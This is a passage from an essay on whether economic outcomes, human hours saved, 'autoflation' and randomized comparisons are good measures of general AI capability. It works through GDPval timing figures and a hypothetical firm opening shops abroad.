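- Teams may release on a fixed schedule, or their larger projects may not be finished yet.
- AI may write code that needs many corrections, which would increase activity without producing much of value.

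The two percentages don't show which of these explanations is right. If finished code now waits longer for review, that would suggest missing integration, while larger releases would suggest a problem with the count. Even clear evidence of missing integration would apply to general coding models and the people who use them, so it wouldn't show how well a set of narrow systems could work together.

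### Too much credit and too little

Outcome-based measures can give AI credit for work that people did. If rentosertib earns billions, Insilico's profits will partly reflect years of decisions by chemists and doctors. Someone looking only at profits could mistake a set of narrow tools and a capable team for a general AI system. Thresholds based on economic growth or job losses have the same weakness.

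AI may have an ability even if few people are using it yet. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, partly because rules and working habits had to change. They call adoption and economic growth "lagging indicators", which change only after the technology does.

These two errors don't reliably cancel out. A firm's AI might get too much credit in one department, where experts quietly fix its output, and too little in another, where lawyers refuse to try a system that works.

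There is still a good case for measuring outcomes. A government has to respond to lost jobs and lower tax revenue whether one general system or a thousand narrow ones caused them. Outcomes are also harder to game than a test, because a developer can train a model on similar questions but can't easily fake $100 billion of audited profit.

This defence works well for policies that respond to effects, such as unemployment benefits. It works less well for precautions, since a government that waits for a dangerous ability to show up in economic statistics may act too late. The defence also doesn't require anyone to call the effects AGI. A labour ministry could track employment in translation without deciding whether the AI systems responsible are general or what counts as a single system.

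### Hours, comparisons and the cost of failure

Recording human hours would reduce the risk of giving AI too much credit. Patwardhan and colleagues show how much difference this can make. A professional needed an average of 404 minutes for each graded GDPval task, and GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast, which works out at about 4.5 minutes. But an expert also needed 109 minutes to review the result. If the expert redoes the task whenever the AI's work is worse than a professional's, which happens 61% of the time, the average total is

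4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With the older GPT-4o, which won far less often, the same procedure would have been slower than working without AI. The estimate somewhat understates the AI's benefit because a supervisor might review a professional's work too, but it also somewhat overstates the benefit because it doesn't account for catastrophic mistakes. Even so, the hours measure the AI's contribution much better than its speed alone.

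Mazeika and colleagues offer a measure called "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of a set of projects would fall if clients used the cheapest adequate method for each one. For example, if three projects cost $200 each and an AI can complete one of them for $20, the total falls from $600 to $420, an autoflation of 30%. Because autoflation depends on what AI can do, slow adoption doesn't lower it. But it leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of discovering that they failed. When an agent fails at 97.5% of projects, a client could spend more on checking its work than the few successes would save.

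Comparing the results with the same work done without AI would also help. Suppose the kitchenware firm plans to open ten similar shops abroad. It could choose five at random to open using its AI systems and have staff open the other five without them, with everyone recording how they spent their hours. Ten shops are too few for a precise estimate, but the records could still be informative. If translators and planners worked much less in the AI group but managers worked as hard as ever, the firm would have useful narrow tools that people still had to connect. If the managers' hours also fell, and the shops opened just as successfully with correctly labelled pans, the firm would have good evidence that the software was connecting the tools.
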